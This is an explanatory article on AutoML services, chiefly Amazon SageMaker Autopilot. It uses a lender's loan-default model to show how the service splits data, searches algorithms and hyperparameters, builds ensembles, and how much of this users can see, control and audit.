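# AutoML services and what users lose sight and control of when a service chooses their model

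## What an AutoML service does and what its user hands over

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses software to build a predictive model. The software prepares the data, chooses a learning algorithm, adjusts its settings and compares the results. An AutoML service is a hosted product that does this for a customer. The customer uploads a table of past cases, names the column to predict and receives a trained model minutes or hours later. One of the best known is SageMaker Autopilot, from Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

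A lender, for example, might have records of 20,000 past loans and want to predict which new applicants will default. The table has 40 columns, including income, loan amount, years in current job and whether the borrower defaulted. The lender understands lending well but knows little about machine learning. An AutoML service will produce a model for this lender. Knowing how an analyst would do the same job by hand helps show what the lender gives up by using the service.

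### Building a model by hand

The analyst starts with the columns. The default column is the target, which the model will predict, and the other 39 are the inputs, or features. The lender has plenty of data by the usual rules of thumb. Google Cloud's *Introduction to tabular data* recommends at least 50 rows per feature for this kind of problem, which comes to 1,950 loans, and the lender has ten times as many.

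Some borrowers left their income blank. The analyst can drop those rows, fill the gaps with a typical value, or add a column that marks the income as missing. Many algorithms accept only numbers, so the analyst has to convert "employed", "self-employed" and "retired" into numerical columns. The analyst also has to remove columns that cause data leakage, which means they contain information about the target that will not be available when the model is in use. For example, a column of late fees on each loan would predict default very well, but it would be empty for every new applicant because their loans have not started. A model trained on that column would score well in testing and then fail on real applicants.

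The next choice is the learning algorithm. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they earn more than $30,000 or have been in their job for more than two years. Gradient-boosted trees combine hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums.

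Each algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings the analyst fixes before training. Training then finds the values inside the model, such as the weights or split points, that best fit the past loans. One hyperparameter is the depth of a decision tree. A tree of depth 2 sorts borrowers into at most four groups, which is probably too crude. A tree of depth 12 allows 4,096 groups. If it uses them all, 14,000 loans give fewer than four borrowers per group on average, and the tree mostly memorises chance patterns in those loans.

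The analyst divides the data to find out which version works. Of the 20,000 loans, 14,000 might go to training and 3,000 to a validation set for comparing the models. The last 3,000 form a test set, which the analyst leaves untouched until the choice is final. The test set is necessary because, when many models are compared, the best one's validation score is partly due to luck with the particular validation loans.

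Comparing models requires a measure, and accuracy, the obvious choice, can mislead. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that predicts everyone will repay is 90% accurate but useless. A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

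A pipeline is a full combination of data processing, algorithm and hyperparameters. A trial is one training run of a pipeline, and a candidate is a trained pipeline that could be selected. The number of possible trials grows quickly. Three ways of filling in missing values, four algorithms and five values for each of three hyperparameters make 3 × 4 × 125 = 1,500 combinations, which take 50 hours of computing at two minutes each. An analyst, guided by experience, tries a few dozen.

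### What the service takes over

Searching through combinations is tedious, and software can score every attempt, so it is a natural thing to automate. AWS's *SageMaker Autopilot* lists the tasks that Autopilot performs. It identifies the type of problem, handles missing values, selects features, tries a range of algorithms, searches for good hyperparameters, splits the data, ranks the candidates and, if the user wishes, puts the winner into service. The division of labour for the lender looks roughly like this:

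| Step | What an analyst decides by hand | Who decides with an AutoML service |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | What counts as default, over what period, and which past loans to learn from | The user |
| Meaning of the columns | Which facts the lender will have at application, and which it may fairly and lawfully use | The user, sometimes with automatic warnings |
| Form of the columns | How to fill gaps, convert text to numbers and rescale | The service |
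| Algorithm | Logistic regression, trees, neural network or a mixture | The service |
| Hyperparameters | Tree depth, learning speed and dozens more | The service |
| Training | Which hardware to use and when to stop | The service, often within a limit the user sets |
| Comparison | How to split the data, which measure to use, which candidate wins | The service by default; the user can often set the measure or the split |
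| Final test | Which loans to keep apart until the end | Depends on the service |
| Use | Whether to deploy the model, and at what risk to refuse a loan | The user |

Users can easily overlook the final test. Google's service divides the data into training, validation and test sets unless the user specifies another split. AWS says Autopilot splits the data into training and validation sets, so a lender who wants an untouched test set should set some loan records aside before uploading the rest.

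The last row of the table matters most to the lender's profits, and no search over pipelines can determine it. Suppose a default costs the lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500. Lending to an applicant with default probability p pays only if 500 × (1 − p) is greater than 5,000 × p, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. The two dollar figures come from the lender's accounts and are not in the table of loans.

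The service generally makes the choices that software can score against past data, and the user makes those that require knowledge of lending. This division seems to suit a lender who understands loans but not algorithms, though it is less clean than the table suggests. The table assigns filling in blank incomes to the service, but if most of the blanks belong to self-employed people, using the average income is a decision about how to treat the self-employed. Services also help with leakage, which the table leaves to the user. Canvas, Amazon's point-and-click product for building models, includes a data report that looks for signs of leakage, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas FAQs*, and Google Cloud tells users to review any feature that correlates strongly with the target. The user still has to judge whether a warning is right, which can depend on knowing when the lender records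 a late fee.

The user needs to be present for very little of the work. Google Cloud's *Hello tabular data*, a tutorial on predicting which bank clients will buy a term deposit, takes a couple of hours, and Google tells readers they can close the browser window for most of that time. Canvas's fuller build option, which trains several models out of the user's view and picks the best, may also take a few hours.

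### Libraries and hosted services

AutoML comes in two forms, which differ in what the user can later inspect. An open-source AutoML library is code that the user installs and runs on their own machine. A laptop can easily handle a 5 MB file. Anyone who can program can read how the search works, change it, or keep the same version for ten years. With a hosted service, the data goes to the provider, the search runs on the provider's systems, and the user sees only what the provider chooses to display. The user has nothing to install and often no code to write. The provider charges for this. Canvas, for example, bases its training charge for tables on the number of cells, and the lender's table has 800,000.

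A hosted product can also disappear. Models that customers had deployed on AutoML Natural Language, an older Google Cloud text service, stopped working on May 30, 2024, and Google closed the service that August. A library on the lender's own computer doesn't carry this risk, but somebody has to maintain it, and a lender who cannot read code gains little from being able to inspect it. Some components of a hosted product can also be public. For example, the AutoML tool from the data platform company Databricks uses well-known open-source packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM, according to Microsoft's documentation for the tool.

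AutoML libraries came before the cloud services. In 2013 Chris Thornton, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown presented Auto-WEKA, built on an existing collection of learning algorithms called Weka. They treated choosing an algorithm and choosing its hyperparameters as a single search for the combination with the lowest average error on data kept out of training. They named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, and later systems adopted it, including Auto-sklearn in 2015. Google announced Cloud AutoML in January 2018, at first for images, and released a version for tables in 2019. Microsoft made automated machine learning generally available in Azure, its cloud platform, in December 2018, and Amazon launched Autopilot a year later. In 2020 Amazon researchers also published AutoGluon-Tabular, an open-source library, so Amazon now supplies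 both a library and a cloud service.

Most of the main services are still on the market at the end of 2026, some under new names. Amazon moved Autopilot's interface into Canvas on November 30, 2023, but programmers can still call Autopilot from code, according to AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code*. As of mid-November 2026, neither product was on *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services with an end date. Google sells AutoML as part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflows on Agent Platform* lists the version for yes-or-no predictions like the lender's as generally available, but Google has shut its AutoML products for text and video. Microsoft's AutoML is part of Azure Machine Learning. AI Magazine's *Azure Machine Learning AutoML* (2026) ranked it among the top ten AutoML tools in June, and Berry (2026), in *Azure Machine Learning*,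 described the wider platform as a current product in October. Databricks has pulled back furthest, removing AutoML from version 18.0 of its standard machine learning environment, though iyashk-DB, a Databricks employee, wrote on the company's forum that customers were still using it in mid-2026 and could install it separately.

Amazon and Google are phasing out model-explanation tools faster than model-selection tools. AWS closed Clarify, which estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction, to new customers on July 30, 2026. The same round of changes did not affect Canvas, its AutoML tool, according to Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). Google will shut down its equivalent of Clarify, Vertex Explainable AI, in March 2027 and suggests using open-source packages instead. A lender who signs up today can still get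 a model chosen automatically, but may have to look elsewhere for part of the explanation.

### Visibility, control and auditability

AI Magazine's *SageMaker Autopilot* (2026) credits Autopilot with "allowing full control and visibility". Vendors and reviewers often conflate the two. Visibility is what the user can learn about the candidates, the search and the chosen model. Control is what the user can set, restrict, edit or override in the selection. Auditability is whether a person who did not build the model, such as a bank examiner, can reconstruct and check how it was chosen and how it behaves.

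The provider, rather than automation itself, largely determines how much the user can see and control. Google Cloud sells two AutoML products for the same kind of table. In the simpler one, Google's software chooses the model type, settings and hardware, and combines the best candidates into a final model, called an ensemble. In the other, the user has controls for every step from data splitting to ensembling, and can open a diagram of the process to see the transformed data and the model designs being evaluated.

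Any of the three can exist without the other two. A user of Google's platform described something close to visibility alone in *Outdated Tutorial*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user had set a training budget of one hour, but jobs remained in hyperparameter tuning for more than six. The user could see each job's stage but could not make it keep to the budget. A progress display like this would also give an examiner nothing to reconstruct. This is one person's complaint and may come down to a misunderstood setting.

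A user can control a search without being able to see what happened in it. Suppose the lender removes the postcode column because it may stand in for ethnicity, picks the measure, rules out neural networks and caps the search at two hours. The service returns one model and one score. Neither the lender nor an examiner a year later can find out what else the service tried or how close the second-best model's score was.

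A service can be auditable without being open to its customers if the examiner is bound by a confidentiality agreement. A provider could log every trial, with the data, the code and the random seeds, and show the log only to an accredited examiner. The examiner could then rerun the search and test the model with invented applicants, while the lender who pressed one button to build the model could do neither. Canvas has a milder and more open arrangement, in which someone who built a model without code can share it with a data scientist. The data scientist receives the dataset, the code that transformed it, the list of candidates and the candidate definition notebook, and can recommend a different candidate. The notebook is an editable file in which Autopilot sets out the pipelines it proposes.

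## How SageMaker Autopilot chooses and tunes a model

The lender starts an Autopilot job by specifying where the loan file is, which column to predict and where to put the results. Everything else is optional. Das, Perrone and colleagues (2020), who built the service at AWS, describe what it does next in *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot*. The software first examines the table and proposes up to 10 pipelines. It then trains many versions of those pipelines and ranks the versions by validation score.

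Autopilot now has two training modes. Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) mode, which developed from the 2020 design, searches for the settings that make an algorithm predict best. Ensembling mode, which AWS added in September 2022, trains several algorithms and blends their predictions (AWS, 2022). If Autopilot chooses the mode, it uses ensembling for a file as small as the lender's. HPO mode still shows more clearly how a search works, because ensembling mode relies on AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source library, for most of the work.

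### Splitting the data and reading the columns

Autopilot begins by shuffling the loans and dividing them into training and validation sets. By default, 20% go to validation, according to AWS's programming reference page *AutoMLDataSplitConfig*, which leaves 16,000 loans for training and 4,000 for comparing candidates. In the 2020 design the shuffle is stratified, so both sets contain the same proportion of defaulters. If one borrower in ten defaults, there are 1,600 defaulters in training and 400 in validation. The shuffle ignores dates, so both sets contain loans from 2021 and 2025, although the lender wants to know how the model will do on next year's applicants.

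The software next infers the problem type from the values in the default column. Two values, such as "yes" and "no", suggest binary classification, three or more classes suggest multiclass classification, and a quantity, such as the dollars lost on each loan, suggests regression. According to AWS's *Autopilot datasets and problem types*, these are the three types for tables, and the user can specify one instead of leaving the choice to the software. A lender who codes loans as 0 for repaid, 1 for late and 2 for defaulted should probably specify the type, because those codes could be read as either classes or quantities.

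Autopilot also infers what type of data each of the 39 input columns contains. It counts the numerical values and blanks, measures the length of text entries, and labels the column as numbers, categories, free text or another type. An ambiguous column can get two labels, and different pipelines then treat it differently.

Autopilot's guesses about column types can be odd. Das and colleagues show a script it generated for a table of telephone customers, which treats the area code as a number and the customer's state as free text. Area codes have no meaningful order, and neither do the lender's postcodes. If Autopilot reads postcodes as numbers, a logistic regression can only model risk as rising or falling steadily from 10001 to 90210. Decision trees are less affected because they can split the range into many pieces.

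Autopilot also checks whether one of two classes is much less common than the other, as defaulters are, and adjusts the pipelines if so. Das and colleagues report that this improved predictions significantly, but they do not describe the adjustment. A common method is to give the rare cases extra weight in training, which raises the predicted probability of the rare class. That would matter to this lender, whose break-even point is a default probability of about 9%. Autopilot has therefore set how every column is read, and perhaps how much weight defaulters get, before any training starts.

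### The problem the search has to solve

Autopilot now has to solve the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH) problem. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, in the first version of *Auto-WEKA* (2012), wrote it as a formula. In slightly simpler symbols:

best (A, λ) = argmin (1/k) × [L(A, λ, T₁, V₁) + L(A, λ, T₂, V₂) + … + L(A, λ, Tₖ, Vₖ)], for A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ(A)

A is a learning algorithm, and 𝒜 is the set of available algorithms. λ (lambda) is one complete set of hyperparameter values, and Λ(A) is the set of all values allowed for algorithm A. The allowed values depend on A because algorithms have different hyperparameters; logistic regression, for example, has no tree depth. The software splits the data k times, each time into a training part T and a validation part V. The loss, L, measures how badly a model trained on T predicts V. The expression in square brackets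 is the sum of the k losses, and dividing by k gives their average. "Argmin" means the choice of A and λ that minimizes this average.

A sensible loss for the lender is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. If a single decision tree has an average loss of 0.190 and gradient-boosted trees have 0.150, the boosted trees are selected.

Solving the formula takes a lot of computation because the only way to find the loss of a setting is to train a model with it. The measured loss also varies a little with how the data happens to be split. Thornton and colleagues turned the problem into one search by treating the algorithm as a hyperparameter at the top of a tree of choices. If the search picks gradient-boosted trees, for example, it tunes their settings and ignores the neural network's. This let the researchers use existing methods for tuning a single algorithm to search across all 39 algorithms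 in their tool.

L is the only part of the formula that reflects what the lender wants from a prediction. Speed, ease of explanation and equal treatment of different groups do not affect the result unless somebody builds them into L or restricts the choices. A lender who does not choose a measure lets the service define "best", because Autopilot uses a default measure for each type of problem unless the user names another, according to AWS's *Metrics and validation*.

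### Up to ten pipelines, prepared in advance

A search over everything at once would also include data processing choices, such as how to fill in blanks, whether to group incomes into bands, and how to encode job types. Das and colleagues found this impractical. Data processing adds many hyperparameters, and many of them matter only if others take certain values. They report that more sophisticated search methods did no better in such a space than picking settings at random, and that both needed a large budget to get reasonable results. Running such a search for every new customer would cost too much.

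AWS divided the hyperparameters into two groups. It finds good data-processing settings in advance, using other datasets, and Autopilot tunes only the algorithm's settings on the customer's data.

The work done in advance produces general rules, which the paper calls strategies. For example, one strategy sorts a numerical column into a set number of bins if more than a certain number of its entries are over three standard deviations from the average. In the lender's table, this rule might apply to the income column, because a few borrowers earn millions. The instruction to bin the income column would then be part of a pipeline, which is a strategy fitted to one particular table.

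To find good strategies, the AWS team took a large number of random configurations, ran each on a collection of datasets and recorded the losses in a table. They then looked for the group of 10 that minimised this sum:

Σⱼ min P(i, j), where the minimum is over the configurations i in the group

P(i, j) is the loss of configuration i on dataset j. For each dataset the formula takes only the best result in the group, and Σⱼ adds up those best results over all the datasets. A small invented example has three configurations, three datasets and room for two choices:

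| Configuration | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Dataset Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Configuration 1 has the lowest total, so it would be the best to use alone. But the best pair is configurations 2 and 3, which together score 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.37, compared with 0.47 for 1 and 3 and 0.50 for 1 and 2. Since Autopilot can try all ten strategies on the customer's data, strategies that do well on different kinds of data are more useful than ten similar ones that do fairly well on all of them.

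Autopilot uses a recommendation model that AWS trained beforehand to propose at most 10 pipelines based on the characteristics of the lender's table. Each pipeline pairs one way of processing the data with one algorithm. Autopilot writes a Python script for each pipeline and describes the pipelines in the candidate definition notebook. It then produces one transformed copy of the table for each script before tuning begins.

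How well this works depends on whether the lender's table resembles the ones AWS learned from. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of public datasets was small and that such datasets tend to be cleaner than the ones customers bring. To compensate, they limited how much the recommendation model could learn from those datasets and added guidance by hand. An analyst who knew that most of the blank incomes belonged to self-employed borrowers might treat them as a separate group. Autopilot will do something similar only if one of its ten recipes does. The tuning that follows cannot change how the service has chosen to prepare the columns.

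### Tuning with up to 100 trials

In 2020 Autopilot could train up to 250 models per job. In July 2022 AWS announced a lower default of 100 in *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot experiments are now up to 2x faster*. Autopilot needed fewer models because it now started from settings chosen in advance, an approach called zero-shot initialisation. AWS also specified powerful machines for these jobs, and the average time for a job on a file under 100 MB fell from 230 minutes to 120. A user can raise the limit to 750, according to AWS's *AutoMLJobCompletionCriteria*.

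According to AWS's *Training modes and algorithm support*, HPO mode supports linear models, gradient-boosted trees from the XGBoost package and neural networks. On tables of 50,000 rows or fewer, Autopilot uses cross-validation, which means it trains each trial's model five times. It splits the data into five equal parts, called folds, and each time trains on four of them and tests on a different remaining fold. The average of the five results is the trial's validation score.

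Autopilot keeps all five models from the winning trial and combines their predictions. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot adds automatic cross validation to improve model quality* (2021) introduced this arrangement. The lender would receive five models with the same settings, each trained on a different four-fifths of the loans.

#### Dividing the trials between pipelines

Autopilot has to divide a limited number of trials among ten pipelines. Equal shares would waste many trials on weak pipelines. Das and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide coins among machines that pay out at unknown rates.

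Autopilot first allots at least five trials to every pipeline. The second stage can begin once any pipeline has finished five trials, even if slower ones have not. From then on, Autopilot follows the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule. With a small probability ε, the next trial goes to a pipeline picked at random. Otherwise it goes to the pipeline with the best score so far. The team tried more complicated rules, but this one worked better.

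Ten pipelines at five trials each use 50 of the original 250, which leaves 200. If ε were 0.1 and the leader never changed, the leader would get about 182 of those 200 trials and every other pipeline about two, so the early trials matter a great deal. After five random trials per pipeline, the system favoured the best pipeline on more than half of the team's datasets, but one outside the top three on around 20%.

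The team expected to improve on this by replacing the random settings in the opening stage with ones that had done well on other datasets. That appears to be the change AWS announced in 2022. But if the opening stage is still the same size, it takes up half of today's default budget of 100.

#### Choosing the next settings with Bayesian optimisation

For files under 100 MB, HPO mode picks each pipeline's hyperparameters by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a second model that takes much less compute and uses it to predict how well a setting will do before trying it in a training run. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (Perrone, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the separate AWS product that does this. Autopilot waits for five finished trials before using Bayesian optimisation, because the second model needs results to learn from.

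The model that predicts error without a training run is a Gaussian process. For any setting, it gives a predicted error μ (mu) and a standard deviation σ (sigma), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is based on the assumption that similar settings give similar errors. If trees of depth 4 and depth 6 have both had low error, the predicted error for depth 5 will also be low and σ will be small. For depth 15, with no trials nearby, σ will be large.

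This creates a dilemma. The search could try a setting that is almost certain to be slightly better than the current best, or gamble on one that could be much better or much worse. The usual way to compare them, and the default in the AWS engine, is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best error so far, counting it as zero whenever the setting fails to beat it. Thornton and colleagues give the formula:

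EI = σ × [u × Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c − μ) / σ

Here c is the lowest error so far, and u is the number of standard deviations the prediction lies below c. Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, which is also the chance that the setting beats the current best. φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u.

Suppose the lender's best error so far is 0.150 and two settings are in the running:

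| | Uncertain setting | Safe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error μ | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| u | −0.333 | 1 |
| Φ(u) | 0.369 | 0.841 |
| φ(u) | 0.377 | 0.242 |
| Expected improvement | 0.0038 | 0.0022 |

The software picks the uncertain setting, even though its predicted error is worse than the best one already found. This setting has only a 37% chance of improving on the best, against 84% for the safe setting, but when it does, the average improvement is about 0.010, four times that of the safe setting. The software then trains a model with it, adds the result to the Gaussian process and calculates again. Several trials can run at once, and Das and colleagues found no substantial loss of quality when they ran ten in parallel.

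Perrone and colleagues tuned two XGBoost settings on a marketing dataset, repeating the experiment with 50 random seeds, and Bayesian optimisation beat random search at every number of trials. But two settings are easy to search. When the AWS team included all the data-processing choices, Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search, which is why Autopilot tunes only the algorithm.

Autopilot also limits the search to a set range for each hyperparameter, partly to stop jobs from failing. For example, training very deep XGBoost trees on large datasets can run out of memory, and such trees also tend to overfit. In HPO mode, the user gets the best setting within the ranges AWS set.

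### Stopping weak trials early

Some trials look weak long before they finish. Gradient-boosted trees improve as the software adds trees, and a neural network improves with each pass through the data, so the software can check the validation score during training and stop the weak trials early.

In 2020, the AWS tuning engine already had a simple rule for stopping weak trials early. It compares a trial's score partway through with the scores of earlier trials at the same point, and stops the trial if its score is worse than the median. This can stop a trial that improves slowly at first but would have finished with the best score. Perrone and colleagues reduced this risk by letting every trial run for a minimum period first. They also tried requiring ten complete trials before the rule took effect. That gave slightly better final models but saved less time, so they dropped the requirement.

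Successive halving is more systematic. It gives many settings a little training, discards the worst, and gives the survivors more. Despite the name, the fraction that survives need not be half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, keep a third by default. Starting with 27 settings and a maximum of 27 units of training, where a unit might be ten trees, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Settings still in | Units of training each | Cost |
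|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 units. Training all 27 settings to the end would take 27 × 27 = 729 units, nearly seven times as much. These numbers illustrate the method and are not Autopilot's published settings.

Cutting this hard works if good settings perform well early. A neural network with a low learning rate may perform badly after one unit and be the best after 27, but the first round would eliminate it. Hyperband, the method that Li and colleagues propose, protects against this by running the elimination process several times, each time starting with fewer settings and training them longer before the first cut. With the same maximum of 27 units, the first run starts with 27 settings at 1 unit each, the second with 12 at 3 units, the third with 6 at 9 units, and the last trains 4 settings for the full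 27. Each run uses roughly the same amount of compute. In their experiments, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on a range of problems, mostly involving neural networks and other models that are slow to train.

Autopilot's own gains were smaller. In November 2022 it adopted Hyperband for jobs with at least 100 trials on files over 100 MB, and AWS announced in a second notice that jobs would run up to twice as fast (2022). The average job time fell from 345 minutes to 203 on files between 100 MB and 1 GB, and from 2,010 minutes to 1,053 on larger files. Users get this speed-up without changing anything, but they do not choose which trials to abandon.

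### Blending models in ensembling mode

In 2020, Perrone and colleagues at AWS accepted that combining many models could improve accuracy but warned that a large ensemble might take too long to produce a prediction. Autopilot did not yet build ensembles. AWS now recommends ensembling mode for any file under 100 MB.

Ensembling mode can use eight algorithms, compared with three in HPO mode. Three of the eight are packages for gradient-boosted trees: LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost. Two more, random forests and extra trees, average the predictions of many separate trees. The remaining three are a linear model and two neural networks. AutoGluon trains a selection of these as base models, then trains another model to combine their predictions.

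The combining step, called stacking, can go wrong if the combining model is trained on the base models' predictions for their own training loans. Suppose one base model is a deep tree that has memorised those loans. Its predictions for them would be almost perfect, so the combining model would rely on that tree, ignore the other models, and perform poorly on new applicants.

Out-of-fold predictions avoid this. AutoGluon decides how many folds to use; with five, the lender's 16,000 training loans form folds of 3,200. A base model trains on 12,800 loans and predicts the other 3,200. After five rounds, each loan has a prediction from a version of the model that was not trained on it. AutoGluon does the same for every base model and puts each one's predictions in a column of a new table. In this table, the tree that memorised its loans no longer looks accurate. The stacking model trains on the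 table to learn how much weight to give each base model.

Suppose the stacking model gives boosted trees a weight of 0.5, a random forest 0.3 and a neural network 0.2. For one applicant, the three predict default probabilities of 12%, 18% and 30%. The combined prediction is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 30 = 17.4%, well above the lender's break-even point. AutoGluon can add more stacking layers, which makes the final calculation longer and harder to follow.

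Autopilot repeats this process in 10 trials, or between 5 and 10 according to AWS's *Advanced model building configurations*, a guide to Canvas. A trial here is much bigger than in HPO mode. In an example from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot is up to eight times faster*, one trial uses all eight algorithms with two levels of stacking, and another uses only the boosted trees. Training eight algorithms with five folds each takes 40 runs before any stacking. Each trial returns only its best model, which is usually an ensemble but can be a single base model. Autopilot then ranks these models by the chosen measure and selects the top one, even if its lead is small enough to be due to chance.

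AWS tested the two modes on public datasets. For files between 1 and 10 MB, ensembling took 26 minutes on average, and HPO mode with 100 trials took 77 minutes. Ensembling also did better on yes-or-no predictions in every size band. For files of 1 to 5 MB, its F1 score, which balances the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of its warnings that are right, was 0.629 against 0.587. AWS describes the improvement over the older 250-trial setting as consistent across sizes and problem types. That is an overstatement, because ensembling did very slightly worse in two of the five size bands when the target was a quantity. For a yes-or-no prediction like the lender's, the results favour ensembling, at least on F1.

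A lender who scores a few hundred applicants a day can also tolerate slower predictions. The user can still see which candidate was selected, but Autopilot and AutoGluon choose the base models, the number of layers and each model's weight.

### Which mode the loan file gets

A user can pick a mode or leave the choice on automatic. In automatic mode, Autopilot looks at the size of the file:

| | Ensembling mode | HPO mode |
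|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice for | Files under 100 MB | Files over 100 MB, or of unknown size |
| Trials by default | 10 | Up to 100 |
| Kinds of algorithm | 8 | 3 |
| How it searches | Different sets of algorithms and settings, each with stacking | Bayesian optimisation, or early stopping of weak trials above 100 MB |
| What it returns | The best base model or ensemble | The best trial, as five combined models if the table has 50,000 rows or fewer |

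The lender's 800,000 cells make a file of roughly 5 MB, assuming about six characters per cell, including commas. That is far below the 100 MB threshold, so Autopilot uses ensembling. The lender would need about 400,000 loans with the same columns to exceed the threshold.

The rule has a practical basis, since training dozens of models takes longer as files grow. In AWS's tests, ensembling was almost six times as fast as 100-trial HPO for files under 1 MB, but less than twice as fast for files between 10 and 100 MB. However, size is only a rough guide to which method suits a dataset. If the lender added a column of long notes from loan officers, the file could pass 100 MB with no new loans, and Autopilot would switch from eight algorithms to three.

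Storage settings can have the same effect. If Autopilot cannot read the size of a file, it falls back on HPO mode. AWS lists three situations in which this can happen, including when a job runs inside a virtual private cloud (a closed-off part of Amazon's network) and the storage holding the data accepts requests only from inside that network. A bank might well require this. Two lenders with identical loan files could therefore get different kinds of model because one has stricter network security, unless they choose the mode themselves.

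## What the user can see and change

The lender can choose the training mode and several other settings before an Autopilot job starts. AWS's *Create Regression or Classification Jobs for Tabular Data Using the AutoML API* describes how programmers set them in code. AWS's *Create a Regression or Classification Autopilot experiment for tabular data* covers the same job in Studio Classic, an older point-and-click interface.

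| Setting | What the lender can choose | What Autopilot does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Ensembling or HPO | Decides from the size of the file |
| Algorithms | Any of those the mode supports | Starts from all of them |
| Input columns | Which to use, and whether each holds numbers, categories, text or dates | Uses all of them and infers their types |
| Measure | One from AWS's list | Uses the default for the problem type |
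| Validation data | A percentage of the loans, or a separate file | Takes 20% at random |
| Weights | How much each loan counts (ensembling mode only) | Counts every loan equally |
| Budget | Number of candidates, time per trial, total time | Runs 10 trials in ensembling mode or up to 100 in HPO mode |

Some of these settings fix problems that the defaults create. Autopilot's random split ignores dates, but the lender can upload the loans from 2021 to 2024 for training and those from 2025 as a separate validation file, so that Autopilot compares the candidates on how well they predict a later year. The lender can also mark postcodes as categories, which stops Autopilot from treating them as quantities.

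Weights let the lender build the cost of mistakes into the search. A default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender could give each defaulter a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1. Autopilot uses the weights to train, evaluate and select candidates, and excludes any loan with a blank weight. But a weight of 10 also multiplies the model's predicted odds of default by about 10, so the break-even odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 1. The lender should therefore raise its cut-off for refusing applicants from a predicted risk of 9% to 50%. If it kept the old cut-off, it would turn away many good borrowers.

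The settings can depend on each other. According to AWS's *AutoMLCandidateGenerationConfig*, programmers should not supply a list of algorithms when the mode is set to automatic. A lender who wants only linear models, perhaps because they are easier to explain to refused applicants, has to choose another mode first. Users can also have the winning model deployed automatically, so it can start scoring applicants before anyone has read a report on it.

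None of these settings controls the range of tree depths that Autopilot searches or how each pipeline fills in blank incomes. To change those, the lender has to edit code that Autopilot generates.

### What Autopilot produces before training

AWS's *Autopilot notebooks generated to manage AutoML tasks* lists three reports from each job. Autopilot produces two of them, the data exploration notebook and the candidate definition notebook, before it trains any models.

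The data exploration notebook describes the lender's table, including any duplicate rows, missing values, unusual rows and correlations between columns (AWS, *Autopilot data exploration report*). Autopilot also scores each column from 0 to 1 for how well it predicts the target. The column of late fees would probably score close to 1, which should make the lender suspicious. Autopilot gives each warning one of two grades, based on its estimate of how likely the problem is to hurt the model.

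A low-severity warning can still matter. In AWS's example, Autopilot ignores 0.14% of the rows because a stray character makes their target values unreadable. That share of the lender's table would be 28 loans, and if the character appeared only in the entries for defaults, Autopilot would ignore 28 of the 2,000 defaults.

The notebook reports missing values one column at a time and correlations only between numerical columns. The lender could learn that 8% of incomes are blank without finding out that most of the blanks belong to self-employed people. Still, the notebook arrives early enough for the lender to stop the job, correct the table and start again.

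The candidate definition notebook lists the processing steps, algorithm and hyperparameter ranges for each proposed pipeline. An analyst can edit all of these, as well as the number of tuning runs and the type of machine, and then run one section or the whole notebook. For example, the analyst could add a rule that treats self-employed borrowers with blank incomes as a separate group, or allow deeper trees. Running the edited notebook starts a new search, which costs extra and leaves the models from the original job unchanged.

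AWS's *CreateAutoMLJob* describes an option that generates definitions of the candidate pipelines without training any models. A lender's analyst can use it to review the pipelines before the lender pays for training.

The processing code is the most exact account of what happens to the columns. An analyst can read a pipeline's Python script to find out whether it replaces a blank income with the average, the median or something else. Neither the script nor the notebook explains why Autopilot proposed those pipelines for this table, a choice that depends on AWS's recommendation model.

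### Is Autopilot still a white box?

The subtitle of Das and colleagues' 2020 paper calls Autopilot a "white box", meaning that users can look inside it. The description was fair at the time because Autopilot wrote out its pipelines as code that users could edit. It became harder to defend once Autopilot automatically chose ensembling for small files.

According to *Candidate definition notebook*, a page from a copy of AWS's guide archived in June 2023, candidate definition notebooks were "not available for ensembling mode". A lender with a 5 MB file who left the mode on automatic would therefore not have received one. The current version, AWS's *Find and run the candidate definition notebook*, omits the exclusion but does not state that ensembling jobs now produce the notebook. AWS's *AutoMLJobArtifacts* lists the notebook's location as an optional part of a job's output. That proves little,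 because the page also lists the data exploration notebook as optional, even though AWS says every job produces one.

So it is unclear whether the lender would get the notebook today. The easiest way to find out is to run a small job in ensembling mode, which needs at least 500 loans, and look for the file. The lender could also choose HPO mode, which the exclusion never covered. Going by AWS's own tests, an HPO job would take about three times as long and predict defaults somewhat less well.

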